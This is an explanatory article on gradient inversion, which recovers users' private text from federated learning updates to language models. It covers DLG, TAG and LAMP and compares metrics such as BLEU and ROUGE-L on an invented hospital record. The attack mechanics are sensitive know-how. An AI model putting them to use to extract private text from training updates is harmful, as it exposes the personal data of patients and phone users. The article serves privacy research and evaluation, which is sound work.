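# Recovering text from federated learning gradients: methods, and measurement by accuracy, BLEU and ROUGE-L

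## Federated learning, tokens and what a gradient contains

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that many parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, and they had phones in mind. A phone keyboard predicts the next word better if its model trains on what people really type, but that text includes passwords and private messages. Under federated learning, the text stays on the phone, which uses it to work out how the model should change and sends only the change.

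Google later used federated learning in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it in iOS, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). The paper also describes a second use, in which a few organisations, such as hospitals, train a model together because they cannot pool their records.

The change that leaves the phone or the hospital is a long list of numbers called the gradient. Since *Deep Leakage from Gradients* appeared in 2019, researchers have repeatedly shown that they can reconstruct much of the underlying data from a gradient, a process called gradient inversion. The amount of text they recover ranges from all of it to none, and depends mostly on how the gradient is computed.

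### One round of training

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on a piece of training text. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and the learning rate, η, controls the size of the step.

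Avent and colleagues divide a federated round into five steps. The server picks some clients; a phone may qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on free wi-fi. The server sends the chosen clients the current weights, and each client computes an update on its own data. The server then combines the updates and applies the result to the shared model, which is the starting point for the next round. On phones, a typical training run takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each.

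What exactly the client computes depends on the protocol. McMahan and colleagues defined two. In FedSGD, client k computes one average gradient g_k over its n_k examples, and the server updates the weights w by

w_new = w − η · Σ (n_k / n) · g_k

where n is the number of examples across all the clients in the round. In FedAvg the client first takes several training steps of its own and sends back the weights it ends up with, which the server averages. A client with 100 texts that makes five passes over them, ten texts at a time, takes 50 steps before it sends anything. If it makes one pass with all its texts in a single step, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD.

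FedSGD is the simpler case for an attacker trying to recover the text, because the update is a gradient computed at weights the attacker knows. A FedAvg update is the sum of many small steps, and the client computes all but the first at intermediate weights that never leave the device.

Papers do not always use the names FedAvg and FedSGD strictly. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) presents its attack under "FedAvg" but defines FedAvg as a plain average of raw client gradients, which is FedSGD under the original definitions. Checking what the client computed is therefore safer than relying on the name.

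Several parties can observe a round, and they do not all see the same thing.

| Observer | What the observer gets |
|---|---|
| Server, ordinary protocol | Each client's update separately |
| Server, with secure aggregation | Only the sum of the clients' updates |
| Eavesdropper on one client's connection | That client's update |
| Another client in the same round | The shared model before and after, and from these the average update of the other clients |

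Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but nothing else about the individual updates. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes an eavesdropper in its threat model, with the same powers as the server.

The last row of the table is less obvious. Shrikanth and colleagues point out that every client receives the weights θ_t at the start of one round and θ_{t+1} at the start of the next. The difference divided by the learning rate is the average gradient G over all c clients. The curious client knows its own contribution, G_own, and can take it out:

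R = (c · G − G_own) / (c − 1)

R is the other client's gradient when the round has two clients, but with a hundred clients it is an average over the other 99, which is much harder to use. The subtraction also requires that the client know η and c, and that the server apply the plain average with nothing added.

### From a sentence to a matrix

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones. The BERT model's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives the example of "lossless", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "loss" and "##less", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. Because of this splitting, a text usually has more tokens than words, so a "length of 32" is ambiguous without a unit.

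The model then looks up each token in a table of embeddings, which are vectors of length d. BERT and GPT-2 add a second vector that represents the token's position in the sentence, while some newer models introduce position later, inside the attention layers. Either way, a sentence of n tokens becomes a matrix with n rows and d columns. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768.

This matrix passes through a stack of transformer blocks. At the start of each block, the model multiplies it by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token. The model compares a token's query with the keys of the others to get a set of proportions, then averages the values in those proportions to get the token's new vector. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) writes the output as softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)·V, where M is a mask with 0 where one token may draw on another and minus infinity where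 it may not. Further linear layers follow.

The two kinds of model differ in their mask. In an encoder such as BERT, each token draws on every other token in the sentence, while in a decoder such as GPT-2 it draws only on itself and the tokens before it. Accordingly, a decoder learns to predict the next word, while BERT learned to fill in blanked-out words. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024) plainly explains both kinds of model, as well as fine-tuning, the later training on a particular task, which takes much less computation. Most of the private text is introduced during fine-tuning.

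Whether the model is a decoder or an encoder makes a large difference to recovery. In a decoder, the fifth vector depends only on the first five tokens, so an attacker can test a guess at the opening of a sentence without knowing how it ends. In an encoder, changing the last word alters every vector after the first block.

### Why the gradient contains the input

McMahan and colleagues recognized from the start that updates could leak information. They argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will usually contain much less. But they noted in a footnote that if the model's input is a list of which words occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. They expected the summed gradients of denser networks to be harder to attack. These gradients are harder to attack, but the same mechanism operates in them.

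The query, key and value steps are all linear layers, of the form Y = XW + b, where X is the input, W the weights and b the bias (in some models the bias is absent). Take one input row x. Its j-th output is

y_j = x_1·W_1j + x_2·W_2j + … + b_j

If the weight W_ij grows by a tiny amount, y_j grows by x_i times that amount and no other output moves. The effect on the loss is therefore x_i times the effect of y_j on the loss:

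∂L/∂W_ij = x_i · ∂L/∂y_j

The bias moves y_j one for one, so its gradient is just ∂L/∂y_j, the output gradient. When X has several rows, their contributions add up, and in matrix form the weight gradient is

∂L/∂W = Xᵀ · ∂L/∂Y

while the bias gradient is the sum of the rows of ∂L/∂Y. *SPEAR* (2024), a work on recovering batches of images, has both results with the matrices transposed, and *DAGER* (2024) applies the first to the query, key and value layers of language models.

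For example, a layer with two inputs and one output might have a private input of (2, 3) and an output gradient of 0.5. The client then sends a weight gradient of (2 × 0.5, 3 × 0.5) = (1, 1.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5. The attacker divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets (2, 3), without guessing or knowing anything about the rest of the network. If the layer had no bias, the attacker would still learn that the input is some multiple of (1, 1.5).

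Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that a single input to a fully connected layer can be computed from the gradients, wherever the layer sits in the network, if at least one output gradient is not zero.

Suppose the client adds a second input, (4, 1), also with an output gradient of 0.5. Alone, this input would give a weight gradient of (2, 0.5). The client sends the summed weight gradient, (3, 2), and a bias gradient of 1. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (3, 2), which is the average of the two inputs and matches neither. Averaging the gradients instead of summing them gives the same ratio, since the factor of 1/2 cancels.

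The inputs also cannot be recovered from these three numbers alone, because the inputs (1, 4) and (5, 0), with the same output gradients, produce exactly the same update. The derivation in *ARES* (2026) shows that, in general, the ratio is a weighted average of the inputs, with the output gradients as weights. These weights can be negative, so the ratio may not lie between the two inputs. For example, if the second output gradient had been −0.25, the ratio would have been (0, 5), which is outside that range.

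Real layers have hundreds or thousands of outputs, and each one gives the attacker a different mixture of the same inputs. With enough different mixtures, the attacker can determine the space in which the inputs must lie, provided there are fewer inputs than the hidden dimension d. The exact recovery methods depend on this limit.

In an image network that begins with a linear layer, one picture is one row of X, so a client who trains on a single picture is in the favourable case above. In a transformer, every token is a row, so the gradient from one 20-token sentence mixes 20 inputs, and the gradient from a batch of eight such sentences mixes 160. If an attacker sees only the combined gradient from several clients, the tokens from all of them are mixed together. In one test by Shrikanth and colleagues, 4 clients each had 32 texts of up to 16 tokens, which put up to 2,048 tokens into one gradient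 for a model whose hidden dimension is 768.

### How text differs from images

Gradient inversion worked first on images, and the techniques did not carry over smoothly to text. A reconstructed image can be slightly wrong and still show its subject, but a surname is either right or wrong. For example, when Geiping and colleagues reconstructed photographs from the gradients of a trained network, a capercaillie's feathers came out bluer than in the original, but the bird was still easy to recognize.

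Text is the easier target in one respect, because the candidates are finite. The attacker knows every row of the embedding table, and each token in the private sentence corresponds to one of those rows. Trying every sentence is infeasible (30,000 possible tokens in ten positions make about 6 × 10⁴⁴ combinations), but an attacker who can test tokens one at a time needs only 30,000 tests per position.

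Some methods treat the embeddings as continuous quantities and adjust them in small steps, as image methods do with pixels. They must then round each vector to a real token. A vector that is nearly right may round to a neighbouring token, which may have a different meaning. Feng and colleagues found enough pairs of tokens with close embeddings and different meanings to base a defence on them, in which the client swaps its words for such neighbours before training.

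Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, measured the rounding problem. Their attacker has the output vectors of GPT-2's last layer, which leak more than gradients do, but the rounding step is the same. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts without any error when they checked up to 2,000 of the nearest tokens at each position, and 97.5% when they checked up to 10,000. The second run also had twice as many optimisation steps, so the wider check may not explain all of the improvement. But they found that extra steps did little for the tokens that went wrong, which supports their view that the wider check made the difference. Most of the errors were in common function words, whose embeddings lie close together, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. If the same is true of gradients, a recovered text with a few wrong words may well still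 contain the ones that matter to its owner.

An attacker who recovers every word of a sentence may still not recover the word order. *LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "weather is nice" and "nice weather is", which can match an observed gradient about equally well.

### The attacker, and what to settle before measuring

Most of the literature assumes an honest-but-curious attacker. Geiping and colleagues define this as a server that may store and analyse each user's updates separately, but may not alter the architecture to suit the attack or send out weights that differ from those of the real shared model. A malicious server may do both. In the toy case, if the server can choose weights that make the output gradient of (4, 1) zero, the mixing disappears and the ratio is (2, 3) again. Kalikman and colleagues note that clients who inspect the model they receive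 may notice the manipulation. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, explains that clients can also be either honest-but-curious or malicious.

Honest-but-curious attackers can differ in what they know beforehand. Methods normally assume that the attacker knows the weights and the tokenizer. Some also assume that the attacker knows each text's exact length or its label, meaning the correct answer in a classification task. Balunović and colleagues assume the label is known, arguing that with two classes and small batches an attacker could try every combination of labels. This argument is reasonable for movie reviews marked good or bad, but it weakens quickly as the number of classes or texts grows.

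Anyone assessing recovery therefore has to specify six things before running an attack: the model, the task, the attacker, the length of the texts, the batch size and the score. The model determines d and the mask. The task determines the loss and therefore the output gradients. Predicting the next token puts more information into the gradient than sorting texts into two classes, so the experiments in *DAGER* concentrate on classification, where recovery is harder. Specifying the attacker means stating the protocol, which party observes the update, what that party may change and what it already knows. Length and batch size should match the deployment in question. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that many published successes depend on simplified architectures or idealised training not found in real systems.

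An attack's results can depend heavily on the conditions under which it is tested. In its original paper, DAGER recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly from the gradients of GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT. When Shrikanth and colleagues ran it on the combined gradients of several clients, using Pythia and GPT-J models, it did not recover a single exact sentence in any configuration.

The paper's main test gives an example of a usable statement about text recovery. Pythia-160M was fine-tuned to predict the next token of movie reviews, and an honest-but-curious client tried to recover the combined text of four other clients. Each of the four had 32 reviews of at most 16 tokens. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 reviews without an error, an exact sentence rate of 78.1%. This rate does not show whether the other 28 reviews were recovered almost whole or not at all, so measuring that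 requires a different score.

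## Accuracy, BLEU and ROUGE: how each score is computed

Scores for partial recovery compare a recovered text with the original and return a number from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100). Different scores can rank the same recovered texts in opposite orders. Take an invented line from a hospital record:

*the patient was given ten milligrams of morphine*

Suppose three attacks return these texts:

- **A:** *patient was given ten milligrams of morphine the*
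- **B:** *the patient was given two milligrams of morphine*
- **C:** *morphine of milligrams ten given was patient the*

A has "the" at the end instead of the beginning, B has the wrong dose, and C is the original backwards. To keep the arithmetic simple, each word here is one token. Below, x is the original, x̂ is the recovered text, and |x| is the number of tokens in x.

### Token accuracy, position accuracy and exact recovery

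Token accuracy is the share of the original's tokens that turn up anywhere in the recovered text. If c(w; x) is the number of times token w occurs in x, then

token accuracy = Σ_w min(c(w; x), c(w; x̂)) / |x|

The minimum prevents an attack from gaining extra matches by repeating a token. A and C both score 8/8 and B scores 7/8, so a reversed sentence scores higher than a sentence with one wrong word.

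Position accuracy compares the two texts place by place:

position accuracy = (number of positions i where x̂_i = x_i) / |x|

B again scores 7/8. C scores 0. A also scores 0, because moving "the" to the end shifts every other word one place to the left.

In *Decepticons*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022) call this score "total accuracy" and argue for reporting it instead of token accuracy, which they consider too easy to achieve. An attacker can often read the bag of tokens directly from the gradient of the embedding table, without altering the model. They did this for GPT-2 with 13,824 tokens of Wikipedia text and recovered 93.1% of them correctly. If such a simple step nearly reaches the maximum, token accuracy cannot separate a strong attack from a weak one. They also argue that an unordered list of thousands of tokens from many users may reveal little about any one person; even eight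 different words have 40,320 possible orders.

The second argument depends on the length of the text. In a short message, the words alone can reveal a lot: anyone could guess the meaning of "morphine", "patient" and "milligrams" in any order. Suliman and Leith (2022), who attack the next-word model from Google's Gboard keyboard in *Two Models are Better than One*, point out that a list of the words someone typed is enough for keyword surveillance. Token accuracy is a reasonable score for that threat.

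Position accuracy also suits some attacks better than others. The attack in *Decepticons* matches each recovered vector to one of the known positions in the text, so a mistake usually leaves the other tokens where they belong. A method that builds a sentence from left to right may skip a token, and then every later token counts as wrong. The resulting score can be misleading, as with A, which scores 0 although a reader would understand it at once.

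The exact sentence rate is the strictest of the accuracy scores. For M original texts,

exact sentence rate = (number of originals recovered without any error) / M

A, B and C all count as failures. Shrikanth and colleagues require every token to match in the same order, with none missing or added. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026), Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues are slightly more lenient, because they convert both texts to lower case and reduce each run of spaces to one before comparing them, though they keep the punctuation. They also use a different unit, the sentence. The clients trained on windows of 32 tokens, which the researchers joined after decoding and split at sentence-final punctuation marks.

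An attack can recover nearly all of the text and still have an exact sentence rate of zero. When a model trains to predict the next token, the last token of a text is only a target, so it does not affect the part of the gradient that DAGER examines. Shrikanth and colleagues give this as a reason DAGER recovered no exact sentences in their tests. If an attack returned our sentence without "morphine", it would not count as an exact match, although seven of the eight words would be right.

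The exact sentence rate is calculated over the number of originals, so false outputs do not affect it. To account for false outputs, Shrikanth and colleagues report precision, the share of an attack's outputs that exactly match an original. With a reduced version of their attack on GPT-2, they accepted 57 candidate sentences, of which 38 were exact, a precision of 66.7%. An attacker would not know which 19 were wrong, having no originals to check against.

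### BLEU

BLEU was introduced in 2002 to score machine translation. Its designers wanted an automatic measure whose scores would match human judgments of how close a translation was to a professional one. They used single-word matches as a sign that the translation had the right content, and matches of several words in a row as a sign that it read fluently. In text recovery, these longer matches show that the attacker has the words in the right order.

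A run of n consecutive words is an n-gram. The original has eight 1-grams, seven 2-grams (or bigrams) such as "the patient", six 3-grams and five 4-grams. For each length n from 1 to 4, BLEU uses the share of the recovered text's n-grams that also occur in the original:

p_n = Σ_g min(c(g; x), c(g; x̂)) / (|x̂| − n + 1)

Here g runs over all n-grams, and c counts occurrences as before. Taking the minimum is the "clipping" in "clipped precision". Without it, an attack that returned "the" eight times would have a p_1 of 1, because every word it returned occurs in the original. With clipping, only one "the" counts, so p_1 is 1/8.

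BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP · (p_1 · p_2 · p_3 · p_4)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the recovered text is at least as long as the original, and exp(1 − |x|/|x̂|) if it is shorter. Without this penalty, an attack could score well by returning only the parts most likely to be correct. An attack that returned just "ten milligrams of morphine" would have perfect precision at all four n-gram lengths, but its brevity penalty of exp(1 − 8/4) would lower its BLEU to 0.37.

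In A, all eight words occur in the original, as do six of the seven bigrams, five of the six 3-grams and four of the five 4-grams. The product of 1, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5 is 4/7, and its fourth root is 0.87.

The wrong dose in B lowers BLEU more. The word "two" belongs to one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams, none of which match, so the precisions are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5. Their product is 1/16, and its fourth root is 0.50.

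How much a wrong word lowers BLEU also depends on its position. If an attack got the dose right but returned "codeine" in place of "morphine", BLEU would be 0.84, because the wrong word is at the end of the sentence and so belongs to only one n-gram of each length. A wrong dose lowers BLEU much more because more n-grams contain it, not because the dose matters that much more to the patient's privacy.

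C shares no bigram with the original, so p_2 is 0 and the whole product is 0. Any text without a matching 4-gram also scores 0, even if many of its words match. Some software avoids these zeros by adding a small amount to the counts. A text of three words has no 4-grams, so plain BLEU does not work even for a perfect recovery.

BLEU-2, which Shrikanth and colleagues use, stops at bigrams:

BLEU-2 = BP · √(p_1 · p_2)

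A scores 0.93 on BLEU-2 and B scores 0.79. The order is the same as for BLEU, but the gap is much smaller.

Over many texts, sentence-level BLEU scores each text separately and averages the results. Corpus-level BLEU, the original form, adds up the matches and the n-grams over all the texts, then computes one set of precisions and one brevity penalty. Suppose an attacker recovers our sentence perfectly and recovers a second sentence of eight distinct words in reverse order. The sentence-level average is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50. At corpus level, the precisions are 16/16, 7/14, 6/12 and 5/10, which give a BLEU of 0.59. Parampottupadam and colleagues report both, as "S-BLEU" and "G-BLEU".

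### ROUGE

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of scores for machine-written summaries. The question there was how much of a human-written summary the machine had covered, so the denominator is the number of n-grams in the human's text. This makes ROUGE-N, in its original form, a measure of recall:

ROUGE-N = Σ_g min(c(g; x), c(g; x̂)) / (|x| − n + 1)

The numerator is the same as in BLEU's p_n. ROUGE-1 counts single words, so this version equals token accuracy if both use the same units. ROUGE-2 counts bigrams and gives 6/7 for A, 5/7 for B and 0 for C.

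ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. The LCS of A and the original is the seven words from "patient" to "morphine". In B, it is "the patient was given" followed by "milligrams of morphine", again seven words. Reversing the sentence leaves no two words in their original order, so C has an LCS of one word. From the LCS, Lin computes recall, precision and an F-score that combines them:

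R = LCS / |x|, P = LCS / |x̂|, F = (1 + β²) · R · P / (R + β² · P)

The constant β sets how much recall counts. With β = 1, the formula becomes 2 · LCS / (|x| + |x̂|), which is the version Shrikanth and colleagues use. Lin defined ROUGE-L as the F-score, but in the summarisation contests of the time β was so large that only recall counted. Text recovery papers still use both versions. Balunović and colleagues report F-scores for all three ROUGE measures, while Parampottupadam and colleagues describe their ROUGE-L as recall.

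Recall, precision and the F-score are equal when the two texts have the same length, as they do in A, B and C. The choice between them therefore matters little for attacks that assume the length is known, but it does matter when an attack returns too much or too little text. The fragment "ten milligrams of morphine" has a ROUGE-L recall of 0.5 and an F-score of 0.67. If an attack returned the whole sentence followed by eight invented words, its recall would be 1, but its F-score would still be 0.67. If only recall were used, an attacker could raise the score by padding the answer.

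| Score | A: "the" moved to the end | B: "two" for "ten" | C: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy | 1 | 7/8 | 1 |
| Position accuracy | 0 | 7/8 | 0 |
| Exact recovery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 | 1 | 7/8 | 1 |
| ROUGE-2 | 6/7 | 5/7 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 7/8 | 7/8 | 1/8 |

A scores much higher than B on BLEU, because moving a word to the end breaks few n-grams, while a wrong word in the middle breaks many. On position accuracy, B is nearly perfect and A is at or near zero, because the moved word shifts every position and the wrong word affects only one. The two tie on ROUGE-L, because each mistake shortens the LCS by one word. If a paper reports only one of these scores, that choice determines how heavily each kind of mistake counts.

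ROUGE-L can also give too little credit for correct phrases that appear in the wrong order. Lin illustrates this with the sentence "police killed the gunman" and two bad versions, "the gunman kill police" and "the gunman police killed". The second keeps both halves of the original intact, but the longest common subsequence can include only one of them, so both versions score 0.5. ROUGE-2 scores the second version higher. Attacks on gradients can also recover two phrases correctly but join them in the wrong order. If "The patient was given ten milligrams of morphine" is recovered as "Ten milligrams of morphine the patient was given", ROUGE-L is only 0.5, though ROUGE-2 is 6/7 and nothing in the recovered sentence would mislead a reader.

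Lin also notes that ROUGE-L can never exceed the F-score for single words (ROUGE-1). A large gap between the two means that the attacker has the words but not their order. A small gap does not show that the order is right, because even randomly ordered words get a fairly high ROUGE-L. If an attacker had the eight words in our example and put them in random order, ROUGE-L would average 0.47, while ROUGE-2 and position accuracy would each average 0.125.

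Balunović and colleagues ran an earlier attack called TAG on BERT gradients from sentences that were typically 5 to 9 words long. TAG scored 78.9 on ROUGE-1, 53.3 on ROUGE-L and 10.2 on ROUGE-2, all out of 100. It found most of the words but very little of their order, since the ROUGE-2 score is about what chance would produce. A reader who saw only the ROUGE-L score might wrongly conclude that TAG had pieced together half of each sentence.

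### Edit distance and word F1

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A needs two edits, deleting "the" from the end and inserting it at the beginning. B needs one substitution, and C needs eight edits. Dividing each distance by the length and subtracting the result from 1 gives similarities of 0.75 for A, 0.875 for B and 0 for C. Like position accuracy, edit distance ranks B above A, but a shifted word lowers the score far less.

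Suliman and Leith score their recovered sentences with a ratio of this kind, computed on words and running from 0 to 100. Implementations differ in how they count a substitution. If an implementation counts it as a deletion plus an insertion, and divides the total number of edits by the combined length of the two texts, the ratio equals the ROUGE-L F-score, and A and B tie again.

Suliman and Leith use word F1 to score the first stage of their attack, which recovers words without their order. Precision is the share of recovered words that the user typed, recall is the share of typed words that the attack recovered, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R). A and C score 1 and B scores 7/8. In Suliman and Leith's tests, even a perfect attack could not reach 1, because the Gboard model has a dictionary of 9,502 words. It replaces any other word with a placeholder, so names and slang are lost before the gradient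 is computed. If "morphine" were missing from the dictionary, no attack on the gradient could recover it. A low score may therefore be due as much to the model's vocabulary as to a weak attack.

### Scoring a batch

The gradient of a batch does not contain the order of its texts, so an attack returns them in no particular order. Before scoring, the evaluator must match each recovered text to an original. This step requires the originals, so the attacker takes no part in it.

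Shrikanth and colleagues compute the ROUGE-L F-score of every recovered text against every original. They then use Hungarian matching to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. They use this pairing for all their other scores, give unmatched originals a zero, and average over all M originals.

The one-to-one rule matters most when texts resemble each other, as medical notes often do. Suppose a batch contains our sentence and a second record that reads "the patient was given two milligrams of morphine". An attack recovers the first sentence perfectly and also returns C. Matching each original to its closest output would pair both with the perfectly recovered sentence. The second record would then score 7/8, and the average ROUGE-L would be 0.94. One-to-one matching pairs the second record with C, which scores 1/8, so the average is 0.56. The lower figure is the fair one because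 the attacker learned nothing about the second patient's dose.

Fowl and colleagues pair texts by token accuracy instead. They acknowledge that this may match some texts wrongly and so underestimate position accuracy and ROUGE. Token accuracy doesn't depend on word order, so two originals with the same words get the same score.

For BLEU, they use every original in the batch as a reference for each recovered text, instead of pairing texts. BLEU allows several references because a sentence usually has more than one good translation, but a private text has only one correct version. With several references, an attack can score higher by mixing up details from different victims' texts. If the record "she was given two milligrams of lorazepam" is added to the batch, most of the n-grams that B was missing now have a match. B's BLEU rises from 0.50 to 0.88, although its combination of patient, dose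 and drug is still false.

Padding can also inflate a score. All texts in a batch must have the same length, so software fills up the shorter ones with a special padding token. If our sentence shared a batch with a text of 16 tokens, it would get eight padding tokens, which are easy to guess. Counting them would raise C's position accuracy from 0 to 0.5. Balunović and colleagues remove padding from the recovered texts and leave it out of the ROUGE computation whenever the batch has more than one text. Fowl and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only on users with enough text to fill every sequence.

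### Matching the score to the question

Each score is useful for a fairly narrow question.

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Which words did the client use? | Token accuracy, ROUGE-1 or word F1 |
| How many tokens are in exactly the right place? | Position accuracy |
| How many texts leaked word for word? | Exact sentence rate |
| How many of the attacker's outputs can be trusted? | Precision |
| Did neighbouring words stay together? | ROUGE-2 or BLEU-2 |
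| Did longer phrases survive? | BLEU |
| How much of the text is in the right overall order? | ROUGE-L |
| How many corrections would the text need? | Edit distance |

An evaluator who can report only three scores could reasonably choose ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and the exact sentence rate. ROUGE-1 measures how many of the words were recovered, ROUGE-2 measures how many adjacent word pairs were recovered in order, and the exact sentence rate is the share of sentences recovered in full without error. ROUGE-L is worth adding mainly because so many papers report it.

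In all of these scores, a word matches only itself. Semantic scores such as BERTScore compare language-model embeddings of the two texts, so synonyms and paraphrases also raise the score. Parampottupadam and colleagues left BERTScore out of their main results for this reason. They argue that the privacy question is how much of the original wording leaked, and that a paraphrase is not a literal leak.

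Literal scores are a better default than semantic scores because attacks on gradients try to recover the tokens the client used. Literal scores can miss a leak when the output is a paraphrase. "A man received 10 mg of morphine" would get a low BLEU because it has few words in common with our sentence, yet it reveals almost the whole secret. However, these attacks don't tend to produce paraphrases. When an attack uses a language model to make its output fluent, a sentence with roughly the right meaning may also depend more on what the model rates as plausible in a medical note than on the gradient. A semantic score would probably rate B as almost perfect, even though it gets the dose wrong, because "ten" and "two" appear in similar contexts and tend to have similar embeddings.

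Literal scores still give every word the same weight, so losing "the" lowers token accuracy as much as losing "morphine". Parampottupadam and colleagues therefore also counted medical terms. They used a language model to list the diagnoses, procedures, body parts and drugs in 100 original discharge summaries, which gave 1,440 different terms, and then checked how many appeared in the reconstructions. The attack recovered 260 of the terms with a tokenizer made for radiology and 180 with GPT-2's tokenizer, although the exact sentence rates for discharge summaries, in batches of 64, were almost the same at 42.3% and 42.1%.

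The count also has a weakness, because it credits a term that matches anything on the list, even an entry from another patient. A stricter version would check each term only against the original paired with the recovered text. If that version scored drugs and doses, A would get both right and B would get only the drug right.

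## Recovering text by matching gradients

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient of any text. The oldest family of attacks uses this to search for the client's private text. The attacker makes up an input, computes its gradient, and adjusts the input to bring that gradient closer to the one the client sent. When the two gradients match, the input is likely to be close to the private text.

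Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the procedure under the name DLG. For text it runs as follows:

1. Fill a matrix with random numbers, one row of length d for each token, and make up a random label.
2. Compute the gradient g′ that this dummy input would produce at the current weights.
3. Measure its distance from the client's gradient g, as D = ‖g′ − g‖², the sum of the squared differences over all the weights.
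4. Work out how D depends on each number in the matrix and the label, and move each one a small step in the direction that lowers D.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until D stops falling.
6. Replace each row with the nearest vector in the embedding table and read off the tokens.

Unlike ordinary training, this search adjusts the data and keeps the weights fixed. Step 4 needs second derivatives because D is computed from a gradient.

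A model with one weight illustrates the search. Suppose the weight is 1, the output equals the input x, and the loss is ½(x − t)², where t is the label. The gradient is then (x − t)·x. If the private input is 3 and the label is 1, the client sends 6. An attacker who knows the label and starts from a guess of 2 gets a gradient of 2, so D is (2 − 6)² = 16. With a step size of 0.01, the next guess is 2.24, which lowers D to 10.4, and further steps bring the guess to 3.

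An attacker who starts from 0 ends up at −2, which also has a gradient of 6. If the embedding table held only the values 1, 3 and 5, the attacker would round −2 to 1 and get the wrong token, even though −2 matches the gradient exactly. If the attacker didn't know the label t, more than two values of x would be possible, since x = 6 with t = 5 also gives a gradient of 6.

A real model such as BERT-base has 110 million weights, each with a gradient value to match, while a ten-token sentence has only 7,680 unknown values in its embeddings. For a single short sentence, the difficulty therefore comes more from having to find the right values from a random start than from a lack of information.

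### DLG and TAG

Zhu and colleagues tried DLG on BERT with three sentences from a machine learning conference's website. The model's task was to fill in masked words. At the start, the nearest tokens were gibberish. After 20 steps, the words "annual conference" had appeared in one sentence, and after 30 steps, all three sentences were nearly complete. The paper shows the recovered texts but does not score them.

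These results came from conditions that favoured the attacker. The model had random weights, as it would only at the start of training, and its task was to fill in masked words. Balunović and colleagues point out that this task gives the attacker strictly more information than sorting texts into two classes. When they ran DLG on a pre-trained BERT with a two-class task, the attack recovered few pairs of neighbouring words.

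Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *TAG*, traced part of the trouble to the squared distance. In a pre-trained model, most entries of the gradient are close to zero and a few are large. Suppose one entry is off by 0.1 and a hundred others are off by 0.001 each. The absolute errors add up to 0.1 in both cases, but the single large error contributes a hundred times as much to the squared distance. The search therefore works on a few large entries and neglects the rest. TAG adds a term that counts absolute differences:

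D = ‖g′ − g‖₂ + α · ‖g′ − g‖₁

The first term is the Euclidean distance, and the second is the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences. The factor α is larger for layers closer to the input.

Deng and colleagues also introduced ROUGE to this field. On 100 sentences, TAG's ROUGE-2 was about 2.7 times DLG's, and its other scores were about 1.5 times as high. TAG's scores were still low, with 40.8% of tokens recovered from BERT-base's gradients and a ROUGE-2 of 7.8 out of 100, averaged over three datasets.

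The paper's best-known figure, "up to 88.9%" of tokens, matches a single example in which TAG found eight of a sentence's nine tokens. One of the attack's stopping rules ends the search when the number of correctly recovered tokens stops changing, which an attacker without the original text could not check. For BERT-large, the reported ROUGE-L (53.1) is higher than ROUGE-1 (48.7), which is impossible under Lin's definitions if both are the same kind of score. Either the paper computed the two differently or one of them is wrong.

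### LAMP

LAMP keeps the search over embeddings but changes the distance, adds a penalty, and interrupts the search regularly to try different word orders.

Its main version uses a cosine loss, which Geiping and colleagues had used for images. For a network with l layers,

L_cos = 1 − (1/l) · Σ_i cos(g′_i, g_i)

where g_i is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer i. The cosine measures only whether two vectors point the same way. If the client's gradient is (1, 1.5) and the dummy's is (2, 3), the cosine loss is 0, although the Euclidean distance is 1.8. Large gradients therefore have no advantage over small ones, and every layer counts equally.

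The choice of distance between gradients seems to matter most once the model has learned its task. Balunović and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for two passes over CoLA, a set of short sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and attacked it again. ROUGE-1 fell from 89.6 to 85.8 with the cosine loss and from 87.5 to 40.3 with TAG's distance. Gradients tend to shrink as a model fits its data, which would explain the difference.

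The penalty deals with a side effect of the search. The dummy embeddings kept growing longer, probably because attention depends on dot products and the search mostly corrected the vectors' directions. LAMP therefore adds

L_reg = (average length of the dummy embeddings − average length of the vocabulary's embeddings)²

multiplied by a constant. Together, the gradient loss and this penalty make up the reconstruction loss, L_rec.

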